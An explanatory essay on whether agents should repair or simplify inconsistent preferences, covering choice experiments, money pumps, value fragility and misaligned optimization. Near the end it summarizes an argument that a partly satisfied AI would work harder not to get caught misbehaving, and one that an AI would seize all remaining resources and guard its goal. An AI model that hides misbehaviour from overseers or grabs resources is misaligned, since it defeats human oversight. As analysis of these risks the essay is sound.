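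| | Violations | Changed choices to fit the axiom | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

(In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the axiom.)

Some of the people who left a conflict alone were probably tired. When a version of the experiment gave participants more conflicts to review, they left 33% of the first ones unresolved and 65% of the last ones. Many of the violations also seem to have involved close calls, where a person gives up little by switching. One participant wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose", and switched them all to match the rule.

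In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, presenting the same investments in different ways. When two of a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed the student both and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change either choice, both or neither. If a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the student could rank the three options or decline to. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and made the choices again.

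The students who came back revised 46% of their inconsistent choices and left the other 54% unchanged each time they were asked. When shown pairs of choices that were already consistent, they revised only 1.9%. By the end of the second session, conflicts between different presentations had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and circular preferences had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%.

One inconsistency remained through every round. Some students made a different choice for age 50 depending on whether the screen also showed what could have happened to their investments but hadn't. Expected utility theory treats those lost possibilities as irrelevant. The students may have cared how their retirement compared with what might have been, even after thinking about it for longer.

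The closest evidence on language models is the stock-forecasting test by Andrews and Sarkar, in which a model's contradictions almost vanished when it saw all the questions together. But the test doesn't show which of two conflicting answers the model would keep. Researchers could test this for preferences by showing a model a cycle in its own choices and letting it change a choice, reject transitivity or leave the cycle unchanged.

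### Mistakes and reasons

Nielsen and Rehbeck's average hides large differences between axioms. Bayle and colleagues reanalyzed the data, weighting participants more equally and analyzing each axiom separately. They found that people corrected their choices to fit the real axiom significantly more often than to fit its reversed version for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the rule that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on whether a third is available. When they tested the rule about third options on 451 new participants online, people corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule.

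The evidence that violations of independence are mistakes is weak. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran an online version with 500 people. Participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% too. Those with below-average scores on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either. If people violated independence simply because they failed to think, the careful reasoners should have been the most willing to correct their choices.

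Bayle and colleagues suggest that some people may not understand how a complicated axiom applies to their choices, even when they see the conflict. But people can also have a good reason for breaking an axiom. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, used lotteries that offer such a reason. In one of them, a single random draw decides what both lotteries pay:

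| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. Lottery A has a 62% chance of paying at least €9, compared with 58% for lottery B, so someone who cares only about the money should choose A. But a person who chooses A has a 20% chance of getting nothing and finding out that B would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret might sensibly choose B.

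Herweg and colleagues tested four axioms on 237 people, mostly students, in Bonn. They left out the reversed axioms, whose presence might have made the real ones look better, and let everyone revise all their choices, including consistent ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and obeying it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. Of the violations that fit either definition, about 70% were intentional. Even for transitivity, intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes.

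That 70% probably includes some people who left their choices alone out of inertia, since anyone who never picked the axiom and changed nothing counts as having violated it on purpose. The choice of lotteries also matters. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better than the others, so anyone who violated transitivity there probably wasn't paying attention. Herweg and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose lotteries where regret could matter. People can break the same axiom by accident in one situation and for a reason in another, so an agent has to sort its inconsistencies case by case.

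An agent with a good reason for its choice can often become coherent without giving up that reason by describing the outcomes more fully. If getting nothing when B would have paid €30 is worse than simply getting nothing, a utility function can give the two outcomes different values, and choosing B may then maximize it. An agent could excuse any mistake this way, so one check is whether the same concern affects its other decisions. For example, a person who chooses B to avoid regret should be less drawn to it if they will never learn what the other lottery paid.

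### Stopping a pump without changing preferences

An agent can sometimes protect itself from money pumps by changing how it chooses, without changing its preferences. The simplest way is to plan ahead. The pizza diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. By planning ahead, the diner can see that the waiter's three swaps lead back to the original mushroom slice.

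A diner who knows which swaps are coming can work backward. If they had the onion slice, they would swap it for mushroom, so accepting the onion means ending up with mushroom. They would rather keep the pineapple, so they refuse. The money pump fails because they have paid only a penny, for a slice they like better than the one they started with.

But a waiter can also exploit a diner who plans ahead, as in this pizza version of a pump from Gustafsson's book. The waiter offers to leave the mushroom slice alone for a penny. If the diner won't pay, the waiter will offer onion for free, and if the diner refuses that too, a free choice between mushroom and pineapple. The diner expects to choose pineapple at the end, so they would accept the onion, which they prefer to pineapple. They would rather pay a penny for mushroom than end up with onion, so they pay. They could have kept the mushroom for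 nothing by refusing both offers and then choosing it.

Another approach is to choose a complete plan at the start and stick to it. A diner who compares whole plans will never pay a penny to end up with mushroom when another plan gets them mushroom for free. They might decide to buy the pineapple and stop there, but then they must refuse the onion even though they prefer it. Their preferences also give them no reason to settle on pineapple, since whichever topping they choose, they like another one better.

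In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that agents with incomplete preferences adopt a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Suppose someone owns the Fabergé egg and a dollar, and has no preference between the egg and the wedding album, with or without the dollar.

1. A trader offers the album for the egg and the dollar. The owner has no preference, and accepts.
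2. The trader offers the egg, without the dollar, for the album. The owner again has no preference, and could accept. They would then have the egg they started with and have lost a dollar.

Thornley's policy stops the pump at the second step. The owner has already turned down the egg with the dollar, which is better than the egg alone, so they keep the album. This doesn't go against any of their preferences, because they never preferred the egg to the album.

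This policy never traps an agent that can always keep what it has, as long as its preferences are transitive. Suppose that what it has is no worse than anything it has turned down. If a new offer isn't better, the agent can keep what it has. If the offer is better, the agent can accept it, because the offer can't be worse than anything the agent has turned down. (If it were, transitivity would make the agent's current holding worse than that option too.)

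In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen developed this idea into a formal rule for choosing among plans and proved that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. Following the rule can restrict an agent's later choices. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, the owner has to act as if the album were better than the egg, and a long history of refusals could restrict the owner's choices further. Petersen argues that these restrictions don't in general make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete.

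In arguing for completeness, Gustafsson assumes that a choice should depend only on the options still available, not on what the agent turned down earlier. Under Thornley's policy, two people who own the same album and have the same preferences may have to respond differently to the same offer. That seems a minor drawback for the owner of the egg, who uses memory only to choose between responses that their preferences already allow.

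The policy works much less well for a diner whose preferences go in a circle. After turning down mushroom to buy pineapple, the diner must refuse onion, because they like it less than mushroom. This stops the waiter's money pump, but the diner has to act against their preference for onion over pineapple.

If the waiter now offers mushroom for the pineapple, the policy forbids both accepting and refusing. Keeping the pineapple is worse than taking the onion the diner has just refused, and taking the mushroom is worse than keeping the original slice and the penny they had then. Thornley's policy lets an agent keep the gaps in its preferences, but an agent with a cycle will have to change a preference or keep acting against one.

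### Deals among an agent's own values

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth described an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of values, each with its own utility function and a veto. The committee makes a change only if at least one value gains and none loses. It never returns to an option it gave up, because that would mean reversing an earlier gain. Wentworth concluded that an agent could be impossible to exploit without having a single utility function. However, an agent that is safe from money pumps can still miss opportunities.

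Four years later, Wentworth and David Lorell argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that such a committee would have reason to change. Suppose a foundation values clean rivers and free concerts, but has no exchange rate between them. Next year it will get one of two equally likely offers. One would clean 10 more kilometers of river but mean 2 fewer concerts. The other would add 10 concerts but leave 2 more kilometers of river dirty. Each offer harms one of the foundation's values, so it would refuse either one.

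Before the offer arrives, the two values could agree not to veto it. On average, the rivers would gain

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 kilometers

and by the same calculation the foundation would gain 4 concerts. Both values do better by making this agreement than by keeping their vetoes.

The foundation's choices now fit a utility function:

u = kilometers of clean river + w × number of concerts

The foundation accepts both offers at any weight w between 1/5 and 5. If it expects many offers, it should use the same weight for all of them, or it could lose kilometers of river for nothing, as Alice lost apples. The best agreements avoid this waste, so they lead toward a single utility function. Adopting such a function is still repair rather than consolidation, because the function contains both values.

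The foundation can tell whether such a deal serves both values only if it can roughly estimate how likely each offer is. If the chance of the river offer were only 10%, the original agreement would lose 0.8 kilometers of river on average, so it would no longer serve both values. The foundation could fix this by tossing a coin and accepting the concert offer only on heads. It would then gain an average of 0.1 kilometers of river and 4.3 concerts.

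The agent must also be able to keep the agreement. Once the concert offer arrives, the agreement can do nothing more for rivers, so the agent's concern for rivers favors restoring that value's veto. If the agent can restore it, the other value provides no reason to make the agreement in the first place.

A more basic objection is that some gaps in an agent's preferences may be worth keeping. A person who can't choose between the egg and the album may need more time, and could later regret an exchange rate fixed now. Someone who cares about keeping promises may refuse to trade them for anything else, however good the average result. For these agents, making the deal could mean giving up something they value. The foundation also loses no rivers or concerts by refusing both offers, so it is under less pressure to change than an agent that someone is pumping.

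Wentworth and Lorell's argument is strongest when an agent faces many similar trade-offs, can estimate what is coming and can commit to a policy in advance. A hospital dividing its budget between departments meets these conditions fairly well. An agent that maximizes a simple weighted sum of its values might still spend nearly everything on whichever value takes the fewest resources to satisfy. If some values need a guaranteed minimum, the agent should include it in the policy it commits to.

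### Repairs that change nothing

Even an agent that wants to become more coherent may fail. In an example from Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an agent's preferences among fruit form a circle:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices something odd about oranges. It prefers them to pears directly, but it also prefers pears to apples and apples to bananas, which it likes exactly as much as oranges. It tries to fix the problem by lowering the value of oranges to match pears. Its preferences are now:

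apples > bananas > oranges = pears > apples

After the repair, the preferences still form a circle with three strict preferences and one tie. Suppose a trader charges a penny for each swap the agent considers an improvement. Before the repair, the trader could lead the agent from apples to pears, oranges, bananas and back to apples, and collect three pennies. The same route still earns the trader three pennies, but the swap from pears to oranges is now free and the swap from oranges to bananas now costs a penny.

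The agent went wrong by adjusting one fruit until it matched its neighbor, without checking the rest of the cycle. It would have done better to compare all four preferences and reverse the one it cared about least. If it only slightly preferred pears to apples, it could decide that apples are better, which would end the cycle and leave its other three preferences unchanged.

Grace guesses that failed repairs like this are rarer than successful ones, but she isn't sure. So an agent that makes a series of small corrections may not get steadily closer to maximizing any sensible utility function. It can at least test each correction before adopting it, by checking whether a trader could still lead it through a cycle of trades.

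## What would the agent lose, by its own lights, by adopting a single goal?

An agent can lose something it wanted even by fixing an inconsistency in its preferences. Suppose the pizza diner, whose three preferences go in a circle, builds an app to order pizza for them. The diner gives the app preferences without a cycle, so that no waiter can keep charging it for swaps that lead back to the slice it started with. The app must lack at least one of the diner's preferences. If it prefers onion to mushroom, it will pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for an onion one. But the diner prefers mushroom to onion, so to the diner, the app has paid for a worse slice.

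This loss is small. It arises only when the choice is between onion and mushroom, and the diner can limit it by dropping their weakest preference. If having mushroom instead of onion is worth only half a penny to the diner, each swap costs them a penny and a half, including the fee. Each round of the waiter's pump costs them a penny. The app therefore leaves the diner better off if it prevents more than three rounds of the pump for every two swaps it makes.

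An agent that rewrites its own preferences is in the same position as the diner, because the agent it becomes will make all its later choices. If it adopts a single goal, it drops every value but one, rather than just one preference. An app whose only goal was mushroom pizza would sell the diner's bicycle to buy more of it, and would turn down a friend's wedding invitation so that the diner would be home for the delivery. The app's choices would be consistent with each other, but the diner would object to nearly all of them.

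### What another unit of resources adds

How much the agent loses depends on how much each of its values gains from additional resources. Suppose an agent has 100 units to spend and cares equally about friends, music, learning and wild places. If it stays as it is, it loses 5% of its units to inconsistency (its leak rate) and spends 23.75 on each value. If it could remove all its inconsistencies without using any units, it would spend 25 on each. If it adopts a single goal, say music, it spends all 100 units on that.

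The table compares these choices by the agent's original values, under several assumptions about what r units spent on a value are worth. (The totals are comparable only within a row.)

| Worth of r units spent on one value | Stay | Repair | Single goal | Leak rate at which staying is no better than a single goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 95 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| √r | 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| r up to 20 units, then nothing more | 80 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
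| ln(1 + r) | 12.8 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 91% |
| The four amounts multiply | 318,000 | 391,000 | 0 | 100% |

In the top row, values are linear, so the hundredth unit spent on music adds as much as the first. The agent then has no reason to spread its spending, and adopting a single goal beats staying as it is by exactly the size of the leak. This case is the most favorable to a single goal, but a complete repair does just as well.

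Even here, an agent that drops its other values loses flexibility. If music later becomes twice as expensive, the single-goal agent gets only 50 units' worth of it. An agent that still cared about all four values could switch its spending to learning and get 95, even with its leak. With linear values, an agent can put everything into one value while that is the best buy and still care about the rest.

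Most things people spend money on have diminishing returns. A tenth concert in a month usually adds less than the first. The logarithm ln(1 + r) describes a value like this, and it makes a single goal look very bad. To find the leak rate at which the agent should be indifferent, we can look for the amount R that would be worth as much, spread over four values, as 100 units spent on one:

4 × ln(1 + R/4) = ln(101)

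The break-even point is R ≈ 8.7. The agent would have to be losing about 91% of its resources each period before it did better by adopting a single goal and losing its three other values. The American grocery records suggested a leak rate of about 1%.

The result doesn't depend much on the number of values. With two equal values instead of four, the critical leak rate is 82%, and with ten it is 94%. The rate drops more if the agent has a clear favorite. If music matters three times as much as each of the others, and the agent divides its spending accordingly, adopting music as its single goal becomes better at a leak rate of about 69%.

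Some values can be fully satisfied, as in the row where each needs only 20 units. Even with its leak, the agent has 15 units left after satisfying all four, so by its own lights it loses nothing by being inconsistent. If it adopted a single goal, it would satisfy one value, leave the other three with nothing, and have no use for the remaining 80 units.

The bottom row is for values that are worthless without one another, as a piano is worthless to someone with no time to play it. The agent multiplies the four amounts, so if any of them is zero, the total is zero, and no leak below 100% could justify adopting a single goal.

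### Is value fragile?

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that human values have something like this multiplicative structure. He claimed that a future run by minds that don't inherit human values in reliable detail would contain almost nothing of worth by human standards.

He supported this by imagining minds that have almost all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery or love, but not actually discovering or loving anything, might settle for the feelings alone. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities so important that losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's potential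 value.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because the usefulness of trying new things justifies only limited exploration. An efficient maximizer tries enough options to find a good one and then sticks with it. Humans also want some novelty for its own sake, which he regards as an accident of evolution that other minds have no reason to share.

He adds that some losses would be less serious, and that only certain ones would destroy all value. A simple formula can represent both kinds:

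total value = novelty × consciousness × (friendship + music + learning)

Suppose novelty and consciousness are both at their maximum of 1, friendship and music are each worth 30, and learning is worth 40, for a total of 100. Losing friendship would be serious but would still leave 70, whereas losing novelty would reduce the total to zero.

But if novelty drops only from 1 to 0.95, the total drops only to 95. Grace raises a similar objection to Yudkowsky's argument, pointing out that his examples set a component of value to zero and so are weak evidence about smaller changes. She compares this to calling human faces fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory may leave out the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but a system that learns values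 from many examples probably wouldn't. She also notes that people's values differ, and that a future shaped by someone else's values may still be good.

Grace's objection is a good reason to worry less about small errors, but it doesn't make consolidation safer, because an agent that adopts a single goal sets all its other values to zero. This is the kind of change in Yudkowsky's examples. He points out that such a loss may also be permanent, since a mind that has lost a value has no reason to restore it. An inconsistent agent, by contrast, can leave its inconsistencies to be repaired later.

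Her objection does make repair look safer. An agent that sets exchange rates between its values will probably get some of the rates slightly wrong. In the logarithmic example, suppose a clumsy repair stops the leak but makes the agent spend 40 units on music and 20 on each of the other values, instead of the ideal 25 on each. The total is 12.85, still slightly better than the 12.84 it would get without the repair. Near the best split, moving a unit from one value to another barely changes the total, because the unit does almost as much good in either place. The agent can therefore be quite imprecise about how much its values matter, as long as it doesn't neglect any of them.

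In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agrees that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific, but notes that Yudkowsky has made a broader claim elsewhere. Yudkowsky has suggested that if we had an exact definition of worthwhile happiness and began to change it at random, the value of what an AI produced from it would fall rapidly.

Carlsmith traces the best argument for this to *extremal Goodhart*, a version of the idea that a measure stops being a good guide when someone optimizes for it. Two goals may agree closely on the options an agent normally considers. But a powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, where the best option for one goal may be no better than a random one for the other. For example, saltier soup may usually be tastier among ordinary recipes, but a cook who cares only about saltiness and can serve anything will serve a bowl of salt.

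As Carlsmith says, this argument is incomplete because it doesn't explain when or why the two goals stop agreeing. It may also apply too widely. If any small difference in values is disastrous under extreme optimization, then other people's values are a threat too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, which Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, agree with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, about most everyday decisions. But the classical utilitarians' ideal universe is full of bliss, while the negative utilitarians' may be empty. Taken to its extreme, the argument would lead a person to trust only their present self, since reading a book tomorrow might change their values slightly.

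Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and expects that many people's ideal futures would be far better than one full of paperclips. How quickly value declines as goals diverge remains an open question. But by the same argument, an agent that pursues one of its own values as far as possible risks losing the others. In a normal week, going to concerts may also mean seeing friends and learning something. An agent that wanted only as much music as possible would eventually find ways to produce it without friends or learning.

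In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith grants a version of the fragility claim. He accepts that if a system optimizes extremely hard for long-term outcomes and its values aren't exactly right, the result will be roughly worthless to humans. But he makes an exception for systems that give real weight to something exactly right, even if their other values are wrong. He also thinks AI developers should avoid building systems that optimize this way and aim for ones that follow instructions safely. A rule against certain actions can tolerate more error than a plan for the whole future, because it only has to work in the situations the system faces.

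Carlsmith's exception can make a big difference when values have diminishing returns. Suppose the agent in the logarithmic example becomes obsessed with music but still spends 3 units on each of its other values. The total is then 8.7, compared with 4.6 for music alone and 13.0 for an even split. The agent avoids almost half the loss from consolidation by spending 9% of its resources on the other three values.

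### What happens to the neglected values

These calculations assume that a neglected value gets no new resources. But an agent with a single goal may also use up resources that already serve the others. If it owns a forest and cares only about music, it will stop planting trees and sell the timber to pay for more concerts.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the person can have more of one attribute only by having less of another. The person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot pursues it indefinitely.

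They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. If a neglected attribute were any higher, the robot could reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal, and it would keep doing so until the neglected attribute could go no lower.

In their example, the designer of a website that recommends content cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designer tells the system to maximize only those two.

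We can work through this with some invented starting levels, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero:

| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| After some optimization | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| With revenue as the only goal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The system at first improves the total, because the site started with too little revenue and engagement. The total then falls below its starting level as the system sacrifices the last of the diversity and well-being. A designer who checked the results early would conclude that the narrow goal was working well.

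In this example, the damage stops when the neglected attributes reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where those attributes can fall much further. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push utility to that level or below if even one neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every goal that leaves something out and every method of optimizing it.

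The theorem requires that, for any level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is *compact*. Roughly, this means that changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. They show that diminishing returns are enough to guarantee this under some further assumptions. They define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as

(utility gained from a little more of it) ÷ (resources needed to get a little more of it)

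The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and approaches zero, as the agent gets more of that attribute. Utility and resource use must also each be a sum of separate contributions from the attributes, and another unit of any attribute must always require at least some fixed positive amount of resources.

The agent with 100 units loses less because its values can't fall below zero. If it spends nothing on friends, ln(1 + r) is zero for that value, so a single goal of music is still worth 4.6 in total. The theorem becomes relevant if neglecting a value can do harm. For example, a person who stops buying books only loses the pleasure of reading them, while a person who stops sleeping becomes ill. Before adopting a single goal, an agent would need to know how bad things could get for each value it planned to drop.

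Some values could be satisfied fairly well even if the agent's single goal left them out. Someone who mainly wants there to be no suffering may not mind a universe full of paperclips, since paperclips don't suffer. But making the paperclips could cause suffering, and an agent that cared only about paperclips would have no reason to avoid it.

The model describes what eventually happens when a robot pursues an incomplete goal without limit, but not how long that takes. It also assumes that the goal never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the goal can turn a harmful one into a useful one. At regular intervals, the designer can give the robot a new goal containing the attributes with the highest sensitivity at that time. In the website example, these are initially revenue and engagement, because another unit of either uses far fewer resources than another unit of diversity,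 and a unit of each of the four attributes is worth the same. Once every attribute reaches 5, the sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop.

This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The robot can also be made to leave the attributes outside its goal unchanged, so that any improvement in its goal is a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining this rule with regular updates to the goal leads to the best possible state, if each new goal contains the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot protect many things nobody has told it about.

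An agent can use the same method on itself. A student might think about nothing but exams for a month and then go back to seeing friends. Focusing on one goal for a while can be very efficient, and it isn't consolidation as long as the student's other values still determine when to stop.

### Why anyone would want a single end

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls used the term *dominant end* for a single aim to which a person subordinates all their others. He thought people found the idea attractive because it seems to offer a way to make any decision. For Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, the aim of serving God was supposed to settle even whether to prefer health to sickness or wealth to poverty.

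Rawls conceded that a life devoted to a single aim breaks no formal rule of rational choice, but he wrote that it "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad." He held that what is good for people is varied because their aims are varied, and that people disfigure the self when they put it wholly in the service of one aim for the sake of order.

He also doubted that a dominant end would make decisions as clear as it is supposed to. A broad aim such as serving God can seem reasonable, but it leaves many decisions open, since people disagree about what it requires. A definite aim such as wealth or political power makes decisions clearer, but pursuing it above everything else looks fanatical. Pleasure, which may seem to avoid both problems, also leaves decisions open, because pleasures vary in kind, intensity and duration, and a person who lives for pleasure still has to decide how to weigh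 them against one another.

Rawls distinguished a dominant end from the inclusive aim of carrying out a rational plan of life, which can include many different ends. An agent can therefore reject a dominant end without accepting incoherence.

His objection depends partly on readers sharing his reaction to the fanatic, which a fanatic wouldn't. Diminishing returns help explain why most people do share it. Someone who gives up friends, music and learning to become slightly richer is usually giving up a lot for a little. The objection is weaker for an agent that values each additional unit of a good as much as the last, or whose other values were never very strong.

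Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gives a more sympathetic account of simplifying one's values in *Value systematization* (2023). In his account, an agent comes to see its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone who is upset by a polluted river, a felled forest and a hunted whale may come to think of themselves as an environmentalist. Scientists make similar progress when they replace separate beliefs with a general theory, as when Einstein's theory of relativity included Newton's mechanics as a special case.

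Ngo sees this as a trade-off between simplicity and what he calls *conservatism*, the preservation of existing values and goals. Utilitarians start with much the same moral intuitions as other people, then come to care mainly about maximizing welfare. This gives them clear answers to questions that used to confuse them, but they have to accept some conclusions that most people find repugnant. Ngo thinks utilitarianism therefore appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He notes that people feel the urge to systematize most strongly about morality and rarely about their taste in food.

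A person who systematizes their values can lose something they used to care about deeply. In one of Ngo's examples, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Systematizing can also make an agent more likely to drop a value that doesn't fit with the rest. If an agent merges nine of its ten values into one, the tenth accounts for a large share of the remaining complexity, and dropping it becomes the easiest way to simplify further.

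Ngo expects most agents to stop well before they reach an absurdly simple goal such as filling the universe with one kind of molecule. Such a goal would look alien and undesirable to an agent that still had its earlier values. He also suspects that early human-level AI systems will be more conservative than people. Human brains have less capacity and less data to learn from, so they may need simplicity more.

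### How much simplifying is too much?

A commenter on Ngo's post questioned why an agent would replace several values with one at all. If it values X, Y and Z, and discovers a simpler value W that covers all three, it can use W as a shortcut when it needs to decide quickly. But it should occasionally check that W still leads to X, Y and Z, because those are what it cares about. A person who loves Alice and Bob might support policies that help everyone because Alice and Bob will benefit, without loving everyone equally. The commenter suggested that people switch to W mainly because they forget it was only a shortcut.

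Ngo replied that the values X, Y and Z are often too vague to check against. For example, many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from five people toward one, but wrong to push someone in front of it to save five. They may also think that using a lever or their hands makes no moral difference. Until they systematize these views, they have no settled way to handle such conflicts. An agent that keeps its values as they are will get no clear answer from them in many situations, but simplifying them may change them a lot.

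The commenter answered that a desire for simplicity would have to be very strong to override everything else an agent wants, since "the simplest values are no values, after all." Other readers suggested less drastic ways to settle conflicts. One asked why an agent shouldn't just follow whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Another proposed adding exceptions, such as a rule that X beats Y in a certain kind of situation. Expert chess players seem to learn this way, as their rules become more detailed and full of special cases. But a third reader pointed out that chess players can tell whether an exception was a good idea because they have an overriding goal, which is to win.

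There was also disagreement about whether people who adopt a simple system really change their values. One reader thought that they only write down a simplified description of their values, and feel bad when they follow it against what they still care about. If so, adopting the system could fail to remove inner conflict, because the person's values would still conflict with the system.

Ngo wrote that it isn't desirable to systematize one's values completely or to preserve them completely, and that finding the right amount would require a theory of cognition and morality that nobody has yet.

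An agent can simplify its values in some ways without losing anything. As one commenter observed, if a value is so weak that the others outweigh it in every choice the agent will ever face, deleting it changes none of the agent's actions. But the agent has to be confident about which choices it will face, because a weak value may matter when the stakes for the others are low.

For other simplifications, the logarithmic example roughly shows how much an agent would have to value simplicity. A complete repair is worth 13.0 and music as a single goal is worth 4.6, so the agent would have to value having one goal at 8.4 or more. Each value contributes about 3.3 after the repair, so simplicity would have to matter more to the agent than any two of the things it now cares about combined.

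But an agent that wants simplicity can choose a better goal than music. Suppose it chooses a broader one, such as a flourishing community, and spends 70 units on friends and 10 on each of the other three values. By its original values this is worth 11.5, so simplicity would only have to be worth about 1.6, or half of what one value is worth to it. Staying as it was would still be better at a leak rate of 5%, or at any rate up to about 34%. The agent would also keep spending on music, learning and wild places only while they helped the community flourish, and would stop if it found a way to achieve this with fewer units.

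## How does the comparison change as the agent gains power?

An agent can gain power by acquiring resources, becoming more intelligent, or getting better at altering itself. Resources are the easiest of these to calculate with. The agent in the earlier examples divided 100 units of resources among friends, music, learning and wild places, and lost 5% of the units to inconsistency. Suppose it now has 10,000 units and still loses 5%.

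| Worth of r units spent on one value | Budget | Stay | Repair | Single goal | Leak rate at which staying is no better than a single goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(1 + r) | 100 | 12.8 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 91% |
| ln(1 + r) | 10,000 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 9.2 | 99.6% |
| √r | 100 | 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| √r | 10,000 | 195 | 200 | 100 | 75% |
| r | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| r | 10,000 | 9,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0% |

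With logarithmic values, the leak lowers the agent's total value by about 0.2 at either budget, because losing 5% of any large sum lowers its logarithm by about 0.05, and the agent has four values. Adopting a single goal lowers the total by about 8 at the smaller budget and 22 at the larger one. This loss grows because the ten-thousandth unit spent on music adds almost nothing, while the first unit spent on friends adds as much as it did at the smaller budget. The richer agent would get as much from 36 units spread evenly over its four values as from 10,000 units of music.

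This result depends on how fast the returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of resources, a hundredfold increase in resources multiplies every total by ten, so the break-even leak stays at 75%. If value grows linearly, the break-even leak stays at zero.

### Values that cost almost nothing to keep

Some values can be fully satisfied with limited resources. Suppose an agent needs 10 units each to satisfy its concern for friends, learning and wild places, but always wants more music. The first three values take 30% of a budget of 100 units and 0.3% of a budget of 10,000. If spending r units on music is worth ln(1 + r), dropping those three values would add 0.35 to what the agent gets from music with the smaller budget, but only 0.003 with the larger one.

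Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) apply this reasoning to whole societies in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*. They consider a future in which AI far more capable than people increases world output by several orders of magnitude. A small fraction of that output could then come close to satisfying many values that have diminishing returns. For example, if output grew a thousandfold, a program that costs 1% of output today would cost 0.001% if its price stayed the same.

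An observer could easily mistake the richer agent for one with a single goal, because it spends 99.7% of its budget on music and would spend any extra unit on music too. But if a fire destroyed the wild places, it would take 10 units from music to restore them, which an agent that cared only about music would not do.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar case. Hunger has little influence on someone who has just eaten, and an AI's easily satisfied wants may work the same way. If 90% of an AI's motivation takes little to satisfy and the other 10% is ambitious, then once its developers have satisfied the 90%, it will act almost as if it were wholly ambitious. But it will be much more careful than a wholly ambitious AI not to get caught misbehaving, because its developers could stop satisfying those wants.

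Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a related argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a single unsatisfied preference is enough to make an agent want all the remaining resources. For example, a person's desire for oxygen can be satisfied, but their desire to improve the world may never be, which would make the person insatiable overall. Even a modest goal can absorb resources without limit. An AI that only wanted one particular car to be red could keep using resources to become more certain of its color and to defend it against anyone who might paint it blue.

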